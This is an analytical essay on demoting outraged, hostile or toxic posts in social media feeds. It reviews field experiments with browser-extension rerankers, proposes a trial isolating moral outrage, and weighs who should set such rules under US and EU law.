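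Under this formula, reasoning can offset outrage. An outrage score of 0.9 lowers a post's total by 0.05, and a reasoning score of 0.3 raises it by the same amount. Suppose the report of police abuse (A) scores 0.6 for reasoning, 0.9 for outrage and 0 for everything else. Its total is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the attack on voters (B) scores 0.9 for both stereotyping and alienation and 0.8 for both outrage and insult, its total is about −0.34. The formula therefore ranks A above B. A penalty on outrage alone would do the opposite, because A has the higher outrage score.

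That result depends on the classifiers telling the two posts apart, but the outrage scores correlated strongly with the scapegoating and alienation scores. If A also scored 0.9 on both, its total would fall to −0.05. It would still rank above B, but perhaps below a bland post that scored 0 on everything. The ½ for persuasion and toxicity is also a judgement. A larger fraction would make the ranker mostly penalize hostility, while a smaller one would make it mostly reward signs of constructive talk.

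The formula replaced the platform's order within each batch, which held up to 50 posts on Reddit and X. Engagement still mattered because the platform had already chosen the posts in the batch. On average, a post moved by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50. The ranker did not move photos and videos that had no text, so an author could have kept an attack from being moved down by posting it as an uncaptioned picture, if the platform supplied no text description.

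A platform can also use an outrage score to withhold a boost instead of penalizing a post. In the same experiment, the ranker that added posts challenging political stereotypes used its outrage filter this way. It didn't add posts that failed the filter to other people's feeds, but the score didn't remove those posts from the feeds of their authors' followers. Classifier mistakes are less serious under this rule because the author loses only a chance at extra readers.

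Authors can lower an outrage score by expressing the same hostility more calmly. For example, they could write "Nobody who votes for them should be trusted with children" instead of calling those voters evil. Under the bridging formula, they could also add a personal story or start with "I respect people who disagree".

Professionals would probably learn these tricks first. Facebook's researchers described Spanish political parties as running sophisticated operations to make posts spread as far and fast as possible, and such teams can test different wordings until the score drops. Someone who has just filmed police abuse and posts about it angrily doesn't have the time or practice to do that. An outrage penalty could therefore become less effective against organised campaigns while still demoting ordinary people who are angry about something that happened to them.

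## What field experiments found when feeds were reranked

Moving hostile political posts down in people's feeds on X for a week made Americans feel slightly better about the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale. A six-month experiment with five different rankers narrowed the gap between feelings toward the two parties by about a point and a half. Hiding rude posts altogether reduced the time people spent on social media and, in one trial, worsened their anxiety and depression. None of these experiments tested a rule against moral outrage on its own, so a platform considering one has to extrapolate from these results.

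### How a browser extension reranks a feed

Outside researchers who can't change a platform's ranking can use a browser extension to reorder a volunteer's feed. When the volunteer opens the feed, the platform sends a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post. The server returns the posts in a new order, which the page displays as if the platform had chosen it.

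Sending posts to a server for reranking takes time, and a slow feed could make people leave sooner whatever it contained. The extension therefore sends the control group's posts to the server too, and they come back in their original order after the same delay. In the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, the delay was about three seconds when the feed first opened. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues set their server to return every feed, altered or not, after half a second, for a total wait of one or two seconds. They also introduced the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't drive people to uninstall the extension.

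*Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (Saveski, Gillani and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier extension that swapped whole feeds instead of moving single posts. It showed 1,611 Twitter users feeds belonging to accounts that shared or opposed their politics. People who saw the other side's feed engaged more but didn't understand any better why others held their views. The later experiments select posts by what they express rather than by which side they come from.

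In 2023, Chenyan Jia and colleagues tested reranking in a laboratory study of societal objective functions for social media. Their model scored posts for the eight attitudes that make up AAPA (antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity), and its scores matched those of trained annotators about as closely as the annotators' scores matched each other. Ranking a fixed feed by these scores reduced polarization. But a fixed feed can't show what happens when people scroll through posts from accounts they chose to follow and can leave when they get bored. Jia joined Piccardi's team to test the same model on X.

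### Ten days with more or less hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and accepted only people whose X feeds were at least 5% political. The 1,256 people who finished took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, a browser extension reranked the treatment groups' feeds. In one experiment (727 people, including controls), it moved down posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA), and in the other (529 people), it added more of them. The extension had no access to X's full stock of posts, so it took the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

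Before the intervention, AAPA posts made up about 11% of the posts participants saw and a third of the political posts. The table shows how each treatment group differed from its control group. All the differences in feelings are statistically significant.

| Measure | Less AAPA | More AAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AAPA posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
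| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. The effects didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any change to their experience on X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effect sizes are much less certain, with the 95% interval for the two-point improvement running from 0.15 to 4.06.

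The effects on emotion seem to have been brief. People who saw fewer AAPA posts reported feeling less angry and sad when they answered survey questions in their feed, but their answers about the whole week in the final survey didn't differ significantly from the control group's. Neither treatment affected how calm or excited people felt.

The two treatments shifted feelings by about the same amount in opposite directions, even though they changed the feed by very different amounts. Participants had been seeing about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were AAPA. A 91% cut removes about 15 of these, while a 23% increase adds about 4. Perhaps adding hostile posts does more harm than removing them does good. The added posts also came from the reader's own political side, which may have made them more persuasive. But the estimates of both effects on feelings are too imprecise to support either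 explanation.

Engagement didn't change significantly in either experiment, whether the team measured visits, time, likes, reposts or new posts. But the rates of liking and reposting moved in the same direction as exposure to AAPA. People who saw less AAPA liked 4.15% of posts and reposted 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in their control group. People who saw more AAPA liked and reposted more than their controls. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any true effect is small, but a small loss of engagement could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

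### Why AAPA isn't moral outrage

A furious post can score zero for AAPA. Post A in the four-post example, which denounces documented police abuse, need not mention a party, defend violence or reject compromise. A post can also meet the threshold of four without any anger. For example, someone could calmly write that the governor should ignore the court's ruling (support for an undemocratic practice), that the other party's voters can't be trusted (social distrust), that nobody should make deals with them (opposition to bipartisanship) and that it's better not to have them as friends (social distance).

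Many AAPA posts probably express outrage, because people often attack the other party in moral terms. The experiment can't separate the effect of outrage from that of AAPA, since the team moved posts by their AAPA score and didn't report how many expressed outrage. It therefore supports moving down posts that combine several kinds of hostility to opponents or to democracy. We don't know whether moving post A down would also warm anyone's feelings.

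In an exploratory analysis, people whose feeds contained a higher proportion of posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased evaluation of political facts felt colder toward the other party at the end of the experiment. All three attitudes concern the other party directly, which fits the idea that attacks on a party matter more than anger at wrongdoing. This evidence is tentative because the team didn't randomly vary the eight attitudes separately, and posts often express several at once.

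### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran their experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, and their analysis covers 9,386 people. About 2,700 kept the platforms' own ranking, and the rest were split among five other rankers, with 1,300 to 1,450 people each. Independent researchers proposed three of the rankers in a competition, and the organisers chose the other two, which use Jigsaw's Perspective API. In the table, polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. A dagger marks results that would occur less than one time in twenty if the ranker had no effect.

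| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved constructive posts up and toxic or outraged ones down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Add News | Added posts from credible news outlets | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
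| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

In a preplanned analysis that pooled all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines the gap in how warmly people feel toward each party with the gap in how comfortable they are having friends from each. The warmth gap, measured with a feeling thermometer, narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of roughly 40. The drop in the combined measure was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the change in the warmth gap alone was not.

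The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party narrowed because they warmed slightly to the other party and cooled slightly toward their own. The two changes were about the same size, and neither was statistically significant on its own. Only the first serves a platform that wants its users to dislike opponents less, but someone who thinks blind party loyalty is the problem might welcome both.

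The team had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which is some support for the result, but they shared a control group, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The result is believable mainly because it agrees with the experiment on X.

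Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on most of the other outcomes, including empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about how much the other side supports violence, and news knowledge. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Among participants who weren't Democrats, news knowledge fell by about 0.15 standard deviations. This is one of many subgroup results and may be a fluke, but a platform that replaces or demotes political posts should check for a similar drop.

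### What moving outrage down added

The ranker that moved constructive posts up and toxic and outraged posts down produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization (−0.042), while the one that only moved constructive posts up did not (−0.015). Each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.02, and the two rankers aren't statistically distinguishable, so the experiment doesn't establish that moving posts down caused the larger reduction. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that moving some content down may be an important part of such a ranker.

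Even a clear difference between the two rankers would be weak evidence about the effect of penalising outrage, because outrage accounted for only about 6% of the negative weight in the formula. The benefit could have come from one or more of the other traits the ranker penalised, such as insults, threats or stereotyping.

Add News did just as well without demoting any posts for their content or classifying moral speech. It added posts from 95 outlets that the rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes had judged reliable. Half of the posts came from moderate sources and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones. It chose stories similar to what each person already saw and limited them to 15% of the day's posts. This is an attractive option for anyone who distrusts classifiers of moral speech, although someone still has to decide which outlets are reliable. It also failed at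 its original purpose of increasing people's knowledge of current events.

### User experience and time on each platform

Across the five rankers, polarization fell, but users' reported experience also worsened, by 0.038 standard deviations. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had felt a meaningful connection or learned something useful on each platform, and whether they had seen something that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. The estimated effect on experience is about three standard errors from zero, compared with just over two for polarization, so the evidence for it is stronger.

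The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers produced most of the decline in users' experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting and that people dislike posts that contradict their beliefs. Both rankers also filled part of the feed with posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval did the same and had no significant effect on the measure. The ranker that moved toxic and outraged posts down also didn't significantly worsen the experience, which is a point in favour of reordering a feed over adding to it.

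In the published totals, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues argue from this that a platform can adopt a healthier ranking without losing its users' attention. But these totals match the supplement's figures for the two Perspective rankers alone, so they may not describe all five rankers. A simple average of the five rankers' separate results gives a fall of 0.29 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X.

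The separate results for X and Facebook are more useful to a platform than the combined results. The ranker that demoted toxic and outraged posts raised time on X by 16% (from an average of three minutes a day) and lowered time on Facebook by 7%. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by 17%. A rule that suits one company's business could therefore hurt another's. These figures cover time in a desktop browser, but most people use social media mainly on their phones.

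### Who stayed to the end

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Before the election, 5,700 people answered a survey, and 3,739 (40% of those in the analysis) answered the final one in January. The rankers can't have caused the early losses, because nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they signed up. Later, people in the treatment and control groups answered surveys at almost the same rate.

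Equal dropout across groups helps keep the comparison between them fair, but the people who remained may still be atypical. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find its sample and spent over $400,000, most of it on recruitment. People willing to keep a researcher's extension running for months for two payments of $5 may be unusually patient, or may hardly notice what is in their feeds.

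### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) went further than reranking and hid toxic content. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports their experiment with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. After two weeks of observation, a browser extension was set for six weeks to hide any text that the open-source classifier Detoxify scored above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten people would be expected to call the text toxic. The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

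Overall engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media that the extension didn't filter. If only one company hides toxic posts, it may therefore lose some of its audience to competitors. In their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping people engaged.

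The participants' own posts and comments became less toxic too, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. This is direct experimental evidence from real platforms that changing what people read changes what they write. If toxicity spreads this way, a filter for everyone would reduce it both by hiding toxic posts and by leading people to write fewer of them. The experiment didn't measure whether moral outrage spreads the same way.

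People who engaged less were not necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. People also seemed to want more money to read another hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. Profane posts had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than milder versions. A toxicity filter that treats profanity and hatred alike therefore removes posts people enjoy as well as posts they would rather avoid.

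### A filter that made people feel worse

An overlapping team published the most surprising result in July 2026, in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues). The trial used Perspective API scores to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points.

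For some participants, the team instead hid random posts at about the same rate, and their mental health didn't change. The harm therefore came from losing toxic posts rather than from gaps in the feed. The harm appeared both during the 2024 campaign and in a second round in 2025, and symptoms were still higher when the team asked again after twelve weeks.

The team attributes the harm to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Readers can still learn what a friend cares about from a rude post. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary accounts, as opposed to pages and celebrities, and for people who saw the other party as evil, threatening or less than human. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable affiliation came from the reader's own side.

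This was a preregistered trial with a good control group, but it needs repeating. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, and the team added the loneliness questions partway through. The effect is also large compared with that in earlier studies where people gave up Facebook entirely for several weeks and felt better by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from moving toxic and outraged posts down, but they used a general questionnaire rather than clinical scales.

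The difference may arise because users can still find a post that was moved down the feed, but not one that was hidden. Until someone compares the two directly, platforms have reason to move posts down rather than hide them, and to be more lenient with posts from friends. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

### How large the effects are

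Other ways of reducing polarization have larger effects than reranking, but the effects don't last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. Most of these treatments were single sessions, whereas a ranker can keep running, and it reaches people who would never sign up for an exercise in political understanding.

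| Intervention | Improvement in points | What the points measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average depolarization treatment | 5.4 | Animosity between parties |
| Less AAPA on X, one week | 2.1 | Warmth toward the other party |
| Five rankers, up to five months | 1.5 | Gap between the two parties |

The last two figures aren't quite comparable. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about feelings toward the other party, while some of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmly toward their own. Stray and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ro'ee Levy in which asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side reduced polarization by 0.96 points. Together these results make an effect of one or two points credible.

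It isn't clear how long a ranker's effect lasts. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after their experiment ended, and Stray and colleagues surveyed theirs while the rankers were still running, so neither study can show whether feelings return to their earlier level once the old feed comes back. Stray and colleagues do have evidence that the benefit doesn't wear off quickly during use, since many people had used the new rankers for more than three months by the final survey.

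Both teams also convert their results into years of rising polarization in the United States, about three for the experiment on X and two and a half for the five rankers. The conversion makes the effects sound large because polarization rises by only 0.6 or 0.7 points a year. It would be just as accurate to say that the rankers closed less than a twentieth of a gap of about 40 points.

### Phones, networks and American samples

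The extensions worked only on computers. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so they could still spend much of their time on a phone, seeing the platform's ordinary ranking. If an extension covered 60% of someone's use and the effect grew in proportion to coverage, a measured change of 0.027 standard deviations would become 0.045 with full coverage. The 60% and the proportional growth are guesses, but full coverage would probably produce a larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling people to use X only in a browser.

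The extensions also barely changed the audience for any author's posts, so we can't tell from the trials how authors would respond if a whole platform adopted one of these rankers. The drop in toxicity among people who read fewer toxic posts suggests that the benefit could grow with wider adoption. But authors might learn to evade the classifier, which they have no reason to do in an experiment with a few thousand volunteers.

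All of the effects on feelings about political parties were found in the United States, mostly during an election campaign. A measure built on two parties doesn't carry over easily to a country with seven, where people may love one party, hate two and ignore the rest. Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 62% of the participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The effects may also depend on the platform. Among people who hadn't used X before the rankers started, the pooled effect on polarization was about half as large and not statistically significant.

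### A trial that would isolate moral outrage

None of these trials isolates the effect of reranking outraged posts. A registered trial, *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), comes closer in design. It was designed to measure affective polarization, dehumanization, support for violence and political knowledge after six weeks of hiding toxic posts, with random hiding as one of the controls. The registry entry, last updated in July 2024, lists no results. The trial would show whether toxic posts make people hostile, but it has no separate group for outrage.

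A trial that did could randomly assign people to six groups and move different posts down for each.

| Group | Posts the ranker moves down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | |
| Random | A random selection | A recipe |
| Outrage | Moral outrage with no partisan hostility or insults | Post A, on documented police abuse |
| Animosity | Hostility to the other party's supporters, without outrage or insults | "Nobody who votes for them should be trusted with children" |
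| Toxicity | Rudeness with no moral or partisan content | "Your lasagne is garbage and so are you" |
| Overlap | Posts with all three traits | A tirade calling the other party's voters evil scum |

Keeping the categories separate is the most important part of the design. If the outrage group also saw fewer tirades against the other party, that alone could reduce polarization, and a platform might wrongly conclude that it should demote reports of police abuse. The design includes an overlap group because posts with all three traits may well do the most damage. Every group except the control should have the same number of posts moved by the same distance, since otherwise the most common kind of post would seem to matter most.

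People would need to check the labels on posts from participants' feeds before the trial began. Classifiers that respond to any angry tone would give the outrage and overlap groups nearly the same treatment.

The trial would also have to be large. Judging by the standard errors that Stray and colleagues published, one of their groups had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.048 standard deviations, which is larger than any of the five effects they estimated. A significant result from a group that small probably overestimates the effect. Detecting a difference of 0.027 between two rankers, as in their two Perspective groups, would take roughly 6,500 people per group, or 39,000 for six groups. At the roughly $43 the team spent per participant, this would cost around $1.7 million.

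Money alone might not be enough to recruit a larger sample, since Stray and colleagues say their recruitment nearly exhausted what American market research firms could supply for several weeks. A platform could find 39,000 people in an afternoon and include their phone use. It could also assign whole communities to the same ranker, so that the change affected authors as well as readers, though this would require many more people because members of a community resemble each other.

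The trial should measure feelings toward each party separately, so that liking opponents more isn't confused with liking one's own side less. It should also measure how angry people think everyone else is, because reducing that harm is the strongest argument for an outrage label. Clinical scales for anxiety and depression, and a question about loneliness, would show whether moving posts down has the same drawbacks as hiding them. Tests of news knowledge should include true reports of wrongdoing, and the team should count how many readers those reports lose. A final survey a month after the feeds return to normal would show whether any effects last.

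The team should decide in advance how each result would affect the rule. If downranking animosity warms people's feelings and downranking outrage doesn't, a platform trying to reduce polarization has no reason to act on post A. If downranking outrage corrects people's beliefs about how angry others are but leaves them less aware of real abuses, the trial can measure both effects but can't determine which should count for more.

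## Who may set the rule

A field trial can show that a ranking rule makes people feel warmer toward their opponents, and that fewer people read some true complaints as a result. Someone still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the loss, and at present the company that owns the feed usually decides alone. A company has good grounds to stop rewarding anger with extra reach, but much weaker grounds for penalising anger that many of its users consider justified.

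### The case for acting

The case for acting has three premises. Every ranking favours some values, so a platform can't avoid taking sides by leaving its formula alone. Engagement ranking already promotes angry posts, so the existing feed isn't a fair baseline. And a downranked post stays up, so anyone who looks for it can still find it. If all three hold, a platform that moves angry posts down is only replacing a bad editorial policy with a better one.

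In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected something close to the first premise when Meta, TikTok and Google tried to block a California law on children's feeds. In his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he called a feed personalised by predicted engagement "merely a mirror" of what users seem to want. He reasoned that a company that shows someone cat videos has no opinion about whether cats are good.

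Davila may be right that the company doesn't express a message, but the premise is about how the ranking affects the feed. The 2023 audit of Twitter is evidence against the claim that the ranking merely reflects what users want, since users wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in a chronological feed. Davila himself noted that recommender systems may promote posts encouraging self-harm, which the companies' own standards condemn.

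The first premise holds, and it means that a platform has to justify its current ranking, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement. Someone who accepts that every feed has side effects can still object when a company starts judging which angry posts deserve an audience.

The audit also supports the second premise, at least for Twitter in early 2023. But if the problem is that ranking gives anger an advantage, the obvious remedy is to remove the advantage. Cutting the weight on replies does this without singling out angry posts, whereas an outrage penalty ranked the report of police abuse last in the four-post example. Angry posts may do harm even when the ranking doesn't favor them, but to justify the penalty a platform needs evidence of that harm, beyond the bias of the old formula.

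Researchers who rerank feeds take the third premise seriously. Chenyan Jia co-led the 2024 experiment on X. In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, she says "We didn't remove anything" and explains that her team was wary of censorship concerns. Yet the group shown less hostile content saw 91% fewer of the posts the team had targeted. If every reader had that feed, someone who wrote such a post would hardly notice the difference between demotion and removal.

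In the leading American case, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), both Texas and the US Supreme Court treated demotion as a serious matter. The Texas law at issue listed "de-boost" alongside "ban" and "remove" in its definition of censorship. The justices, who thought Texas would probably lose, described demotion as one way a platform controls its feed.

A defender of downranking can argue that nobody has a right to a particular place in someone else's feed, and that whenever one post moves down, another moves up. This rebuts an author's claim to a particular rank, but it doesn't explain why the platform treated their post differently from a similar one. Downranking is also worse than removal in one respect, because an author can see that a post is gone but may mistake downranking for a lack of interest from readers.

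### The case against

Opponents argue that a moral label is itself a moral judgement, which one company would apply to millions of people who reject it. They add that authors could not see or contest the label. Their most serious objection is that calm defenders of an injustice might draw readers away from its angry victims.

The claim about labels is partly right, because a label can describe a moral claim without endorsing or rejecting it. But the platform makes a moral judgement when it decides that such posts should have fewer readers. Davila made a similar distinction when he wrote that content moderation has a "moral valence" because the rules reflect a company's belief that some content is bad. Such judgements aren't illegitimate in themselves, since newspaper editors make them every day, but a company can't pass off an outrage penalty as a technical improvement.

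The comparison with newspapers is weaker on scale. A reader who dislikes an editor can buy another paper, but someone who leaves Facebook also leaves relatives and local groups. In *Moody*, Justice Elena Kagan recalled that a similar complaint about the influence of a few newspapers had made no difference to the Court. But the Court was deciding whether the government could override the editors. Users can agree that the government shouldn't run the feed and still think the company should give them a say in it.

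A platform can answer the objection about secrecy by telling authors what happened to their posts. The objection about victims is harder to answer. Suppose one resident writes, "Closing the shelter will restore order to the high street," and another replies, "You are putting my brother on the street in January. Shame on you." An outrage penalty demotes only the reply. This will happen whenever the people a policy hurts are angrier than the people who defend it, and a more accurate classifier will make it happen more reliably.

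Choosing a narrower label is better than expecting victims to write calmly to keep their reach, which asks them to control an anger that the other side doesn't feel. Neither resident attacks a party's supporters, so a penalty for partisan animosity would not lower either post. But when the injustice is itself partisan, someone who lost a legal right because of one party's programme may be angry at the people who voted for it, and the penalty would apply to that anger too.

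### Judging manner and not viewpoint

The most familiar defence of such a rule is that it applies to how people speak, whichever side they are on. The chair of a public meeting can stop people shouting without taking a position on the shelter, and those who lose the vote can still accept that the chair was fair.

This defence fails when the manner of a post correlates with its viewpoint. Suppose a town is evenly divided, with 1,000 posts in favour of closing the shelter and 1,000 against. If 10% of the supporters' posts and 40% of the opponents' posts express outrage, and the ranker places all of those too low to be seen, readers will see 900 posts in favour and 600 against. The town will appear to back the closure by 60% to 40%, although the rule never mentions the shelter. The rule would then mislead readers about what the town thinks, even if the platform adopted it to correct false beliefs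 about how angry people are.

Some opinions also cannot be stated calmly. Someone who believes that an official knowingly let people die makes an accusation just by stating the belief. Removing the accusation would change the claim as well as its tone.

Strict neutrality between viewpoints has a drawback too. Texas's solicitor general told the Supreme Court that under the state's law a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but couldn't remove only the posts that supported it. A strictly neutral rule on outrage would treat fury at a massacre the same as fury at the survivors for complaining. Most users would probably want a platform to tell these apart, which requires taking a view. The large platforms already take a view when they disfavour posts supporting Nazi ideology or glorifying rape.

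A company can test its claim to neutrality by comparing how much reach each side loses across many disputes. The claim is more credible if both sides usually lose about the same amount, or if the side that loses more varies from dispute to dispute. The company should have to explain any gap, though a gap isn't proof of bias, because one side may be posting more abuse.

### Letting users decide

If a reader chooses to see fewer angry posts, the people who wrote them have little to complain about, since nobody has a duty to read their posts. Tools for this already exist outside the largest platforms. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to Bluesky, where users can subscribe to different feed algorithms and moderation services, and to Mastodon, where each server has its own policies.

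Governments could try to require such choices. The privacy group EPIC argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the reasoning in *Moody* could permit laws that give users more control or let outside companies offer alternative feeds. In May 2025, Missouri's attorney general announced a rule that would have made platforms let users choose third-party moderators. Masnick (2025) objected in *Missouri AG Thinks Supreme Court Ruling Lets Him Control Social Media Moderation* that this was still a state telling companies how to moderate. The objection has some force, although a law that adds an option interferes less with a company's choices than a law that forbids those choices.

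Letting users choose the rule doesn't make it much more legitimate when few people change the default. It doesn't help authors much either, because most of their followers will see posts through a default that neither the author nor the follower chose. A platform could make everyone choose at sign-up, but people in a hurry may pick the first option.

Letting users choose can also shift harm onto other people. The Twitter audit built a feed from users' stated wishes, and that feed kept posts attacking the other side. The people attacked had no say in this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that even a comprehensive list of values can miss ones that matter in a particular culture. They also recognise a risk that platforms or governments could use value-based ranking to force values on a population.

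### Approval across divided groups

Bridging-based ranking can bury a small group's cause because it rewards agreement between two large groups. Suppose prisoners' families post about deaths in overheated cells, and the average Democrat and the average Republican would both rate the post 2 out of 5 because the subject doesn't interest them. The post would rank below a recipe that both rate 3. Although the rule seems to avoid imposing one party's morality on the other, it leaves the families without protection from either.

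The platform could count the families as a third group, but every extra group gains a veto over everyone else's posts. Someone also has to decide which divisions matter. A feed that bridges Democrats and Republicans may do nothing to bridge landlords and tenants, or two religious communities in the same city.

A company would do better to seek approval for the rule than for each post. It could ask members of both parties, along with groups likely to suffer from its mistakes, whether they accept a rule such as "move down posts that call the other party's voters evil, but leave criticism of officials alone". People can support that rule knowing that it will sometimes protect posts they hate, much as they can support free speech in general. They should see real examples first, including posts the classifier gets wrong, because a rule that sounds fair in the abstract can seem unfair when applied.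 Even then, most members of every group might accept a rule whose harms fall on a few people.

### Public deliberation and outside oversight

A company could also ask a panel of randomly chosen users to hear evidence, debate examples and recommend a rule. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite proposals to give such decisions to community juries. A panel can consider trade-offs that a survey answer doesn't show, such as how many readers it is acceptable for a true report of abuse to lose in exchange for a small drop in hostility.

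The weakness of a panel is that the company usually writes the question and can ignore the answer. A panel may also share the prejudices of the population it comes from, and a few hundred people cannot speak for users in a hundred countries. The panel's recommendation would carry more weight if the company had promised in advance to adopt it or publish reasons for refusing.

An outside body that reviews posts one at a time is poorly placed to judge a ranking formula, because each demotion may look reasonable even if the formula consistently reduces one group's audience. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds, issues binding rulings on individual posts but can only advise on policy. To oversee ranking, it would need data on the whole feed and the power to order changes to the formula.

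A government regulator could set the rule, but governments are often the target of moral anger, so a minister who could define harmful outrage would have an interest in how it was defined. Regulators are better suited to checking whether a company follows its stated rule and measures the damage than to deciding which anger should reach an audience.

### Open conflict as a democratic good

All four grounds aim at a rule that people can accept despite their disagreements. Agonistic theorists of democracy distrust that aim. Chantal Mouffe, the best known of them, argues that reason can't eliminate political conflict and that apparent consensus usually excludes someone. On her account, a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries, people who oppose each other's ideas while accepting each other's right to hold and defend them. A feed with little visible anger might then be a bad sign, because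 the losers of an argument would have nowhere to continue it.

Stray and colleagues cite this tradition in defence of their rankers. They write that they want to "transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. An agonist could accept that goal, but the results don't show that the rankers achieved it. The team chose to measure it by affective polarization, empathy between groups and support for political violence, and a feed that hid every serious dispute could improve all three. Only polarization changed significantly, and people can feel warmer toward opponents because they argue better with them or because they have stopped hearing from them.

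To tell these apart, a study would have to measure whether people still see demands they oppose, can state the other side's case accurately, and take part in politics as much as before. It should also check whether campaigns that upset people can still reach an audience.

The agonistic view also gives a reason to prefer some labels to others. Support for partisan violence treats opponents as enemies, so penalizing it is consistent with open conflict. Opposition to bipartisanship, another component of AAPA, is an ordinary position for an adversary, and someone who refuses a compromise may be representing their voters faithfully. An outrage penalty fits the view worst, because it depends on how intense a conflict is, regardless of whether either side denies the other's right to take part. Agonism is less helpful to people who are already outnumbered and harassed, because a feed with more open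 conflict may give them fewer chances to speak.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly regulates how platforms make and explain decisions such as demoting moralized posts. It doesn't specify whether they should demote them. Article 27 requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform would therefore have to disclose a large penalty for outrage, but perhaps not a weight as small as the −1/18 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

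Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and on freedom of expression, so a company has to consider both the hostility its ranking spreads and the legitimate speech a new rule might demote. Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems as a possible remedy.

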